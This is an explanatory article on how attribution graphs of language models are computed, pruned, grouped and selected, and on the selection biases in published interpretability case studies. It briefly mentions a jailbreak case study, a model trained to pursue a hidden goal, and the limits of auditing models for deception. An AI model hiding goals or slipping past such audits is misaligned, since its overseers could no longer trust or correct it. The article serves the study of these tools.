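# How published attribution graphs are selected, pruned and grouped

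## How an attribution graph is made, and where the analyst chooses

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model produced one output on one prompt. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe in human terms what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the current method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it mostly to a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. In May 2025, Anthropic announced a public library for other models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues on Neuronpedia,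 a website that hosts attribution graphs, reports replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

A published attribution graph is usually a figure with a dozen or so labelled boxes joined by arrows. The graph that the software computes is thousands of times denser, and analysts decide how to reduce it to the figure. They also decide which prompts to study. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Both kinds of decision affect how much the figures can show about language models in general.

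### Features and transcoders

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with large collections of neurons. Every layer reads from a running store of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it.

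Single neurons are poor units of explanation because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they have to spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to do the same job as the MLP layers using units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

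The second network in the Anthropic papers is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If **x** is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations **a** and the imitation **ŷ** of the MLP output are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

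The encoder matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> determines what a feature responds to, and the decoder matrices *W*<sub>dec</sub> determine what it writes. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training pushes **ŷ** towards the true MLP output and penalises activity, so that few features fire at once. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is still 21.7%. A simpler variant, the per-layer transcoder, writes only to its own layer. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the public library, reports that this variant is easier to train but gives denser graphs.

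### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model is made by swapping the original model's MLP layers for transcoder features. It copies the original only roughly, because errors in one layer feed into the next and grow. For the 18-layer model, the best version picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

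For this reason the graph describes a local replacement model, which holds for only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and record the gap between the true MLP outputs and the imitation, the attention patterns, and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. They add the gap back in as an error term and keep the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed at their recorded values. The local model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but because it is built to do so, the match is no evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

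### Nodes and edges

The nodes of an attribution graph are of four types:

- input tokens;
- active features, each at a particular token position;
- error nodes, which stand for the part of the computation that the features fail to reproduce, and which nobody can interpret;
- output nodes, one for each candidate next token.

An edge gives the direct effect of a source node *s* on a target node *t*. For a source feature its weight is

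$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is the activation of the source on this prompt and *w* is the linear weight from source to target, summed over every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. If a "digital" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "say D" feature is 0.5 (the numbers are invented), the edge is 2. Adding up all the edges that arrive at a feature gives its input before the JumpReLU threshold, so the graph accounts for that input in full. A negative edge means that the source holds the target down.

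This arithmetic depends on fixed attention patterns, so the graph shows what information passed from one token position to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer back to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, that attention went there because the word "Aunt" came before it.

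### What pruning, grouping and intervention are for

Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of edges, so analysts prune the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. A node's influence is its share of the effect on the output, summed over all direct and indirect paths using the absolute values of the edge weights. A node pruning threshold of 80% keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the total influence.

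Two scores describe how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that runs through features and bypasses the error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the nodes' influence, so a partly explained node still adds to the score. On a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, a CLT graph and a graph from per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but quite different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

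A pruned graph often contains several features that do nearly the same thing. Analysts group these features into a supernode, which they treat as one unit and give one label. Most boxes in a published figure are supernodes.

The last step is intervention. A graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the activity of chosen features in the original model and checking for the effects that the graph predicts. They multiply each chosen feature's original value by a steering factor, where 0 switches the feature off and −1 reverses its sign. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to match the prediction. The informative results are the knock-on effects further along the chain and the change in the model's output.

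### One graph from prompt to figure

In the running example in *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can hardly have memorised the answer. Because the prompt already includes the "N", the graph explains only the last three letters of the acronym.

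The graph runs backwards from a single target token, "dag", which is in lower case because the model's tokenizer marks capitals with a separate symbol.

The analyst chooses the transcoder, and its type and size both change the graph. For this model, the researchers had cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with 300,000 to 10 million features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. Larger CLTs also learn narrower features, which leaves the analyst more to group. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, and the features became less general as the transcoder grew.

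The next step is pruning. The standard thresholds are 80% of influence for nodes and 98% for edges. They typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

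An analyst also labels the features by hand, looking at snippets of text on which a feature is active and at the tokens it promotes, then writing a short name such as "say DAG". The team sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

Grouping depends on what the analyst considers relevant. Three features in the graph respond to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for an acronym, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. An analyst studying how the model handles capital letters might have kept them separate. The researchers tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. They describe the process as "inherently somewhat subjective".

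The finished figure shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for saying the right initial in the right position, and meet at "say DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The authors suspect that it acts through the attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain. The figures often omit parts that the authors consider necessary but "boring", such as features that indicate only that an addition problem is about mathematics. The authors chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the drawn part accounts for, so the scores above apply to the computed graph and are of little use for judging the figure.

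To test the figure, the researchers had to choose a layer and a strength for each intervention. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and their technique, constrained patching, applies the change up to a chosen layer and blocks indirect effects before that layer. For each supernode, they used the range of layers that suppressed the output most. The usual steering factor was −1. The supernode "say _A", which contains one feature, had only a minor effect on the output at that strength, but an effect appeared at −5. There are reasons to use a stronger intervention here, since "say D_" has six features and "say _A" acts on the output indirectly. Still, the successful suppression reflects a choice of layers and, in this case, of strength that the researchers made after seeing weaker results.

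### Defaults and manual steps

The public library automates part of this sequence. Hanna and colleagues describe the library's steps. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the standard index of Python software, lists default settings for a version built from a copy of the original code.

| Choice | In the acronym graph | In the public library |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | By hand | By hand |
| Target token | The model's own completion, "dag" | Automatic: the likeliest tokens, up to 10 of them or 95% of the probability |
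| Transcoder | By hand | By hand, from a list |
| Pruning thresholds | Default of 80% and 98% | Same default; the user can change it |
| Labels | By hand | By hand |
| Groups | By hand | By hand |
| Part drawn | By hand | By hand, by pinning nodes |
| Intervention layer | The range with the largest effect | The user names the features and their layers |
| Intervention strength | By hand: −1, and −5 in a further test | By hand: the user enters a new value |

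The defaults are less settled than a table suggests. The sample code in the library's own paper sets the edge threshold to 95%. By default, the library also uses another form of patching, which lets knock-on effects develop while the change is under way. Another default is a cap of 7,500 feature nodes, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adopts on the grounds that the remaining nodes are unlikely to matter and large graphs fit poorly in memory. For models that handle images as well as text, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead prunes every edge whose weight is below a small cutoff, and human experts then derive the final circuit. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* offers machine-written labels as an alternative to manual ones.

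A default at least treats every prompt alike, but the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs are a partial exception. Lindsey and colleagues pruned them an extra time to make them easier to explore, and tagged some key nodes beforehand so that the pruning would not remove them.

### Three different problems

Selection bias is error that arises when the cases someone examines or reports differ systematically from the cases a claim is about. For example, Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on case studies in which attention is not the crux of the computation, and that on many other prompts the fixed attention patterns made their graphs "essentially useless". A reader who knew only the published graphs would overestimate how often MLP features perform the central part of the computation.

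Researcher degrees of freedom are defensible choices in an analysis that stay open until the analyst has seen data and that can change the result. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn used simulations and two experiments to show how flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data raises the rate of false findings. They deliberately chose an impossible hypothesis, that people had become younger in actual age, and obtained statistical support for it.

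Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that researchers who perform a single analysis can have the same problem as those who run twenty tests and report one, if the details of their analysis would have been different with different data. Rubin (2017) gives the example of an honest researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire because it fits badly with the other questions in this sample, but who would have kept it with another sample. Gelman (2016) concluded that one must know which analyses researchers would have run on other data, as well as how many they ran.

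"The Garden of Forking Paths" is about significance tests, which attribution graph studies seldom report, but the parallel is fairly close. In these studies, a report that the effects matched the graph serves as evidence in the way a significant result does in psychology. Pruning and grouping are also data-processing choices, and an analyst's choices can depend on the data.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or keep evidence in a way that favours what one already expects. It concerns the analyst's judgment, whereas degrees of freedom are the options open to the analyst. In a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues included in the "Michael Jordan" supernode a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the player's name. They disclose this and explain that a feature can belong to a group if one side of it is relevant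 to the prompt. Nothing indicates that they were wrong. But whoever decides which side is relevant already knows that the prompt is about Michael Jordan, and would probably have labelled the same feature differently in a text about company mergers.

The first two problems can occur separately. Suppose a team draws 100 prompts at random from a large text corpus and reports on every one, but adjusts the pruning threshold for each graph until a clear path appears. The sample is fair, but the share of prompts with a clear path is still too high. Now suppose another team fixes every setting in advance, uses machine-written labels and a steering factor of −1 throughout, and runs this procedure on the basic prompts that Ameisen and colleagues list for developing their method, such as 'The opposite of "hot" is "' and "5 + 3 =". Its results would still be weak evidence about long or unusual prompts,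 because people picked these prompts to exercise simple skills.

Different choices call for different precautions. Random sampling addresses selection but does not stop an analyst from changing a threshold. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not regroup features until a test came out well. They also tried to settle on their case studies before running those tests, so a failed test should not have led them to drop a case. Neither rule affects how they chose the labels. Addressing that would require someone to label the features without knowing the prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues say they did not perform a blinded comparison or formally preregister their hypotheses.

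## The estimate that a quarter of prompts give insight

Lindsey and colleagues present ten case studies in their paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The topics are multi-step factual recall, rhyming poems, circuits that several languages share, addition, medical diagnosis, familiar and unfamiliar names, refusals, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training), written reasoning that doesn't match the model's internal steps, and a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. To generalize from these cases to what language models do, a reader has to treat them as a sample and ask how the researchers selected them. Most of the public information about the selection is a single estimate, that a quarter of prompts give insight.

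### What the estimate leaves open

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", but say the share is "difficult to quantify precisely". They do not report how many prompts they tried, how they picked them, who judged whether an insight was satisfying, or what rule the judges used.

The estimate is less precise if it comes from a small number of prompts. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of the 40 prompts tried had given insight. If the 40 were a random sample from a larger set, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share in that set would run from about 14% to 40%. With 100 out of 400, it would run from about 21% to 29%.

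How the team picked the prompts matters more than sampling error, because no confidence interval corrects for it. Researchers who work with a tool for months learn which prompts suit it. If they then try more of those prompts, the success rate rises even though the tool has not improved. The rate also depends on what counts as a separate prompt. A team that tries five wordings of one question and gets a clear graph only from the last could record one success in five or one in one.

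Whether a prompt counts as a success depends partly on how long a researcher spends on it. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained researcher can see key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. A prompt that a researcher abandons after an hour might have given insight after a day. "Satisfying insight" also falls well short of a full explanation, since Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

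In this section, a prompt is "readable" if its graph gives this kind of insight. The published cases went through three rounds of selection. The researchers chose prompts to try, some of those prompts turned out to be readable, and the researchers then chose which readable ones to write up. The estimate of a quarter covers only the second round. The researchers highlight cases in which they "managed to learn something interesting", so a readable graph with a dull mechanism was less likely to be published. The ten case studies are therefore not a fair sample even of the readable quarter.

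### The existence-proof defence

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling their cases "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools." They offer the cases as existence proofs, meaning concrete evidence that a specific mechanism operates in a certain context. They suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

This defence is sound for claims that something happens at all. One true case is enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme word before it writes the line, however many other prompts failed.

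Selection can still undermine an existence proof if it favours false interpretations. Among several hundred graphs, a few may suggest a tidy story by chance, and an analyst looking for tidy stories will keep them. Intervention experiments are the main protection against this. The paper gives most weight to their effects on the model's output, so an existence proof from an attribution graph is about as strong as the experiment that tests those effects.

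"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also defends its use of case studies. It argues that qualitative investigations are the best judge of a method's value, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. It describes interpretability as a field still in search of the right abstractions, and compares its work to the descriptive science that came before many advances in biology. Its subjective judgment is that the case studies revealed mechanisms the researchers would not have guessed in advance.

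That is a reasonable way to judge a tool, though it does not help estimate how often something occurs. A stain that colours only one type of cell can lead to important discoveries in biology, but counting the stained cells would be a poor guide to the make-up of the tissue.

### Where the wording goes further

In the introduction, Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" before answering, but "sometimes" would fit their evidence better. That evidence comes from selected case studies, such as the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. These cases show that the model can take intermediate steps in a single pass, but not how often it does so on questions that could be answered either by steps or by a memorised shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues also cite earlier research that found explicit two-step recall in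 some cases but not all, and they describe that finding as consistent with their own results.

The claim that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception" has better support. In these mechanisms, several paths contribute to one output. For example, when the model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one path starts from features for Jordan and another starts from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general. Almost every prompt investigated reportedly showed several such paths, which at least gives the claim a denominator, although a vague one. A researcher can also see that a graph has several paths without understanding how the model reached its answer, so the claim may hold for some prompts outside the quarter that gave insight.

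Some of the paths may not be real, because transcoder features are often narrow and can make a single mechanism look like many. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues on Neuronpedia describes an example from rhyming. To predict a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. The reviewers do not yet know whether models combine these rough cues or the transcoder has split up something simpler.

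The paper is more precise about poems. It says that the model "often" plans its rhymes, and reports in a note that features for planned words were found in about half of the poems investigated. A similar note for multi-step reasoning would have made "routinely" much easier to assess.

Anthropic's announcement says the research studied simple tasks "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". This could mean only that each task is an example of a behaviour, as a couplet is an example of poetry. It could also suggest that the mechanism in the example is typical of the behaviour, but the paper's description of its sample does not support that reading. The announcement's wording is more careful elsewhere, as in the finding that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages.

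### How much a readable quarter can establish

Simple arithmetic shows how far the published estimate constrains claims about frequency. Let *m* be the share of readable prompts on which some mechanism appears, and let *u* be its share among the unreadable ones. If a quarter of the prompts are readable, the mechanism's share of all the prompts tried is

$$p = 0.25\,m + 0.75\,u$$

Nobody knows *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall share therefore lies in the range

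$$0.25\,m \;\le\; p \;\le\; 0.25\,m + 0.75$$

| Share of readable prompts with the mechanism | Lowest share of all tried prompts | Highest share of all tried prompts | Share of unreadable prompts that must have it for an overall majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 100% | More than 33% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% | More than 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 75% | More than 67% |

The range is always 75 percentage points wide, because its width equals the unreadable share. Studying a larger number of readable prompts would give a better value for *m* but would not narrow the range. Pollsters have the same problem when three-quarters of the people they contact do not reply. The vagueness of "about a quarter" makes little difference, since the range would still be 80 or 70 points wide if the true share were 20% or 30%.

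Even a mechanism that appeared on every prompt whose graph gave insight could be absent from the other three-quarters of the prompts the team tried. Concluding that it operates on most prompts requires assuming that it also operates on more than a third of those whose graphs gave no insight.

The bottom row of the table matters for safety because a mechanism that no readable graph contains could still operate on up to 75% of the prompts. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues say that if researchers audited a model for signs of deception or hidden goals, there is a "very significant likelihood" that their present method would miss the important computation. They would treat an audit that found no problem as only modest evidence against the model being dangerous.

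These bounds are generous to the published graphs, partly because they assume that the readings are right. If one reading in ten reports a mechanism that the model does not use, the lower bound for a mechanism that seems to appear on every readable prompt falls from 25% to 22.5%. A graph can also miss a mechanism that is present, or describe it misleadingly. Addition may be an example. As the joint review explains, Kantamneni and colleagues presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition don't seem to recover that structure, and instead contain features that work like entries in a lookup table. The reviewers' explanation is that transcoders preserve information but can "shatter" the geometry of the model's representations.

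A second assumption is that *m* can be measured, which requires an analyst to decide when two graphs show the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues say this is difficult because different prompts can activate different members of a family of related features. The reviewers make a related point by calling attribution graphs "execution traces", because a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but does not directly show how it computes *x* + *y*. The ten case studies were also chosen because they were interesting, so *m* is unknown for most of the mechanisms they describe.

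Finally, the bounds apply only to prompts that the researchers tried. The estimate gives no direct information about the prompts people ordinarily send to Claude, which are a different population.

### Failures that follow a pattern

The failures that Ameisen and colleagues published suggest that readable and unreadable prompts differ systematically. If they differed only by chance, *u* would be close to *m*, the readable quarter would work like a random sample, and the range would be too cautious.

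One is the "Aunt Sally" prompt, whose graph leaves out the role of "Aunt". The model completes this prompt by induction, a basic form of copying in which it finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came after it. Researchers had already explained induction in small models made only of attention layers, where specialised attention heads (separate units within a layer) perform it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be seen as "a kind of regression" on this example.

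Another failure involves a multiple-choice question that asks in what year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers B. In the graph, this answer traces back to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)" and, by a direct path, to the token "B". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. On further investigation, the researchers found three features that appear to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers could only guess how the features direct the model's attention.

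The reason for both failures lies in how an attention head works. A head first computes a score for each pair of token positions. If **x**<sub>q</sub> is the residual stream at the position that receives information (the query) and **x**<sub>k</sub> is the residual stream at a position that might supply it (the key), the score is

$$s_{qk} = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

where *W*<sub>QK</sub> is a matrix that the model learned in training. The head converts these scores into an attention pattern, a set of weights α<sub>qk</sub> that add up to 1 for each query position. It then uses a second learned matrix, *W*<sub>OV</sub>, to move information to the query position:

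$$\text{output}_q = \sum_k \alpha_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

An attribution graph holds the attention weights α fixed, so its edges follow only the information that *W*<sub>OV</sub> moves. A feature that matters only because it raises an attention score has no edge for that effect. In such cases, the graph omits the step a reader most wants to understand, which is how the attention weights were set. The features for "Aunt" act this way on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, and the features for a correct answer seem to do the same in the question about the war.

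A graph with this gap can still have good replacement and completeness scores, because both are calculated with the attention patterns taken as given. A researcher who used these scores to filter out bad graphs could keep many that omit the central step.

In the third published failure, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request for harmful software written with scrambled spelling and letter case. Features related to refusal are active at the start of the model's reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They suggest that the transcoder reproduces the model's activity poorly on this prompt because it is so unlike typical text. Low scores would at least be a warning here, because scores fall as error nodes account for more of the influence.

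Some explanations also depend on inactive features. By default, a graph contains only active features, which makes it hard to explain why a model did *not* do something. In the study of familiar and unfamiliar names, for example, part of the reason the model sometimes invents an answer is that its "can't answer" features stay off. The researchers found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin". This method requires a suitable second prompt, which will be harder to find for a long or unusual question.

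The selection can bias estimates in either direction. A mechanism that works through MLP features on ordinary text is probably more common in readable prompts than in unreadable ones. A mechanism that works by directing attention could be nearly absent from readable prompts but common in unreadable ones, so no single correction factor would fix both estimates. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that circuits centred on attention operate "across a wide variety of prompts", but they do not say what share of their failures these circuits account for.

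### Making attention readable

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to several of these prompts with a method that covers attention. They break down the residual stream at each position into features. If feature *i* has activation *a*<sub>i</sub> and direction **v**<sub>i</sub>, the attention score becomes

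$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j \;+\; \text{terms for bias and error}$$

where *i* runs over the features at the query position and *j* over those at the key position. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features. An analyst can list the pairs in order of size and see which ones led the head to attend where it did. The authors also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge in the graph, so that the analyst knows which heads to inspect.

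The second calculation required different tools because the number of sequences of attention heads that can carry information between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this problem, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's activity at a single point into sparse features. They trained one for every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. However, effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear with this method, so the edges may be hard to interpret or may apply only to one particular prompt.

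On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new method found two steps. At the first mention of Sally, a group of heads responds to a first name that follows a title and copies the information "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally". To test this, the researchers chose roughly 3–10% of the heads and suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features that these heads used to find the token. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

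Accounting for attention only partly explained the model's answer to the multiple-choice question. The relevant heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, especially when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option could change the model's answer. How the model computes these features is less clear. They seem to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for the question itself, but error nodes, which represent reconstruction error, obscure the inputs from other tokens.

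Kamath and colleagues also found mechanisms that had not appeared in the earlier case studies. When Claude 3.5 Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow, it uses one set of attention heads that responds when a property fits an object and another that responds when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads, the model's answer changed from yes to no. They found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with "yellow". The same heads appear to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

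This is direct evidence that the choice of tool shaped the earlier sample. Lindsey and colleagues studied the same model, so the checking heads were already there, but a graph with fixed attention could not explain what the heads did. If new tools make other groups of prompts readable, the list of known mechanisms will probably change again.

A graph can also provide satisfying insight while lacking the step that performs the main operation, as one of the earlier successes did. In the original work, the graph for the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' contained edges from features for "small" to features for "large". The researchers suspected that particular attention heads turned a concept into its opposite, but could not confirm this. The new method identified a limited group of heads behind these edges and showed that features for the idea of an opposite help direct them. Suppressing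 those features made the model predict synonyms of "small".

### No updated success rate

Kamath and colleagues give no new estimate of the share of readable prompts. They describe their examples as first attempts, and an analyst still has to search by hand for features that steer attention away from a position. The newly readable prompts cannot simply be added to the old quarter, because the change from transcoders to sparse autoencoders could make some graphs easier to read and others harder. Only a comparison of both methods on the same prompts would show the net effect.

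*Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) announced the joint review the following week, on 6 August. The reviewers say that replications on smaller models have reproduced many of the original findings and generally yield sensible graphs, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. They add that in many cases error nodes are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits. By then, people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, but the review does not report how many of those graphs gave anyone insight.

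The public site Neuronpedia now also offers graphs that include attention nodes for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer success rate for its own models or explained how it chose the prompts behind the original one. The methods paper used randomly sampled prompts to calculate scores, but not to judge whether graphs gave insight.

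Automation could make it practical to measure the share of prompts that give insight. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a pipeline in which a language model does the labelling and grouping that analysts now do by hand. The paper tests the pipeline on 15 existing graphs with one annotating model, GPT-5 mini, and suggests that it could allow a broad search for interesting graphs. Whether such a search would reduce selection bias depends on what researchers report. If they ran the pipeline on a random set of prompts and published every result, they could replace the estimate of a quarter with a measured rate. Publishing only the ten most interesting of 10,000 graphs would instead make the sample far more selective than the one from March 2025.

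Disclosure takes much less work than automation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to image generators, states in its appendix that the case studies came from an exploratory search and that their targets are not an independent sample. It adds that the 86 graphs in its validation tests are those same targets, so readers can tell that the validation results describe selected cases.

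## The capital of Texas: grouping features by hand

Even when a prompt gives a readable graph, the analyst has to reduce its many nodes to a figure with a few boxes. Lindsey and colleagues introduce this step with an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed this prompt with "Austin". A person would probably answer in two steps, first placing Dallas in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. A model might instead have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

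The researchers conclude that the model takes the two steps and also uses a shortcut. They base this on a diagram with six groups of features, labelled "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and on experiments that change the activity of whole groups. The conclusion therefore depends partly on how they grouped the features.

### From features to groups

The table describes some of the features that Lindsey and colleagues put in four of the groups.

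| Group | Some of its features |
|---|---|
| "capital" | Four that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital"; one that also responds in questions about state capitals and in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong; one that responds to words for "capital" in several languages |
| "Texas" | Several that respond to different Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin |
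| "say a capital" | One that promotes the names of U.S. state capitals; one that promotes national capitals more strongly but responds most to lists of U.S. states and their capitals; one that promotes seemingly unrelated tokens but often responds just before the name of a national capital |
| "say Austin" | One that responds to landmarks in central Texas and promotes the token "Austin" |

Grouping keeps some information about a feature and discards the rest. Judging by the text on which it is active, the landmarks feature is about places. The researchers put it in "say Austin" because its most relevant property on this prompt is that it promotes the word "Austin" more than any other. The diagram therefore no longer shows the landmarks. The features in the "Texas" group also represent distinct, specific concepts, but the researchers grouped them because their main role here appears to be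 representing Texas collectively. Both decisions are reasonable for a question about state capitals. For a prompt about what to see on a weekend in Austin, an analyst might have put the landmarks feature in a group about tourist sights.

The text on which a feature is active and the tokens it promotes can suggest different groups. Lindsey and colleagues grouped the landmarks feature by its promoted tokens. They grouped the last feature listed under "say a capital" by the context in which it is active, because the tokens it promotes look unrelated to capitals. They explain that the list of promoted tokens is not always informative, since features in earlier layers work mainly through other features. To decide whether a feature is an output feature, they consider its promoted tokens, the contexts in which it is active and its role in the graph.

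This flexibility lets an analyst partly use the same evidence twice. A feature's role in the graph consists of its connections to other features, so grouping features by role means grouping them by their connections. The analyst may then treat the connections between groups, which the finished diagram is supposed to show, as a finding.

### Two steps and a shortcut

The finished diagram shows the two-step route. The "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from "state". In parallel, the "capital" features activate "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin".

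Another arrow runs from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas". One would expect this shortcut if the model had learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

The size of the shortcut may depend on the grouping. Suppose the landmarks feature gets part of its input directly from the "Dallas" features, which would be unsurprising since both concern places in the same state. This input counts towards the shortcut while the landmarks feature is grouped under "say Austin". If an analyst moved the feature to "Texas", the same input would count towards the first step of the two-step route, even though the model's computation would be identical. Readers can look up individual connections in the paper's interactive graph, but the simplified diagram combines them.

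### The rule for grouping

Ameisen and colleagues say that how they group features depends on the analysis and on the features' roles in the prompt. Sometimes they group features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar effects on the output or similar connections in the graph. They choose based on "the facet which is important for the claim we are making about the mechanism". They also generally want the features in a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction.

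An analyst could check these last two preferences by calculation, but the main rule refers to the claim the diagram illustrates. A diagram made this way can illustrate the claim well but is weak evidence for it, because someone with a different claim in mind could group the same features differently. The evidence has to come from the interventions, which are more convincing because the researchers fixed their groups before measuring the effects.

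The rule also allows polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated things, such as the "synergy" feature in the "Michael Jordan" group. Ameisen and colleagues also put features for other celebrities in that group, so its label is much narrower than what its features respond to.

The researchers tried clustering features automatically, comparing, for example, their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph. This may not have been enough because a clustering method usually applies one measure of similarity throughout, whereas the researchers grouped some of the Dallas features by context and others by the tokens they promote.

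### Why features need grouping

The main reason for grouping is feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns many narrow features where a person would recognise one concept. Examples include the four features for the word "capital" and the lack of a general "say 'during'" feature, described earlier. Without groups, the Dallas diagram would contain many near-duplicate paths, and a reader would struggle to see that they play the same role.

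A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases. The researchers give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. To recover the general concept on a prompt about New York, an analyst has to group the specific feature with the general one.

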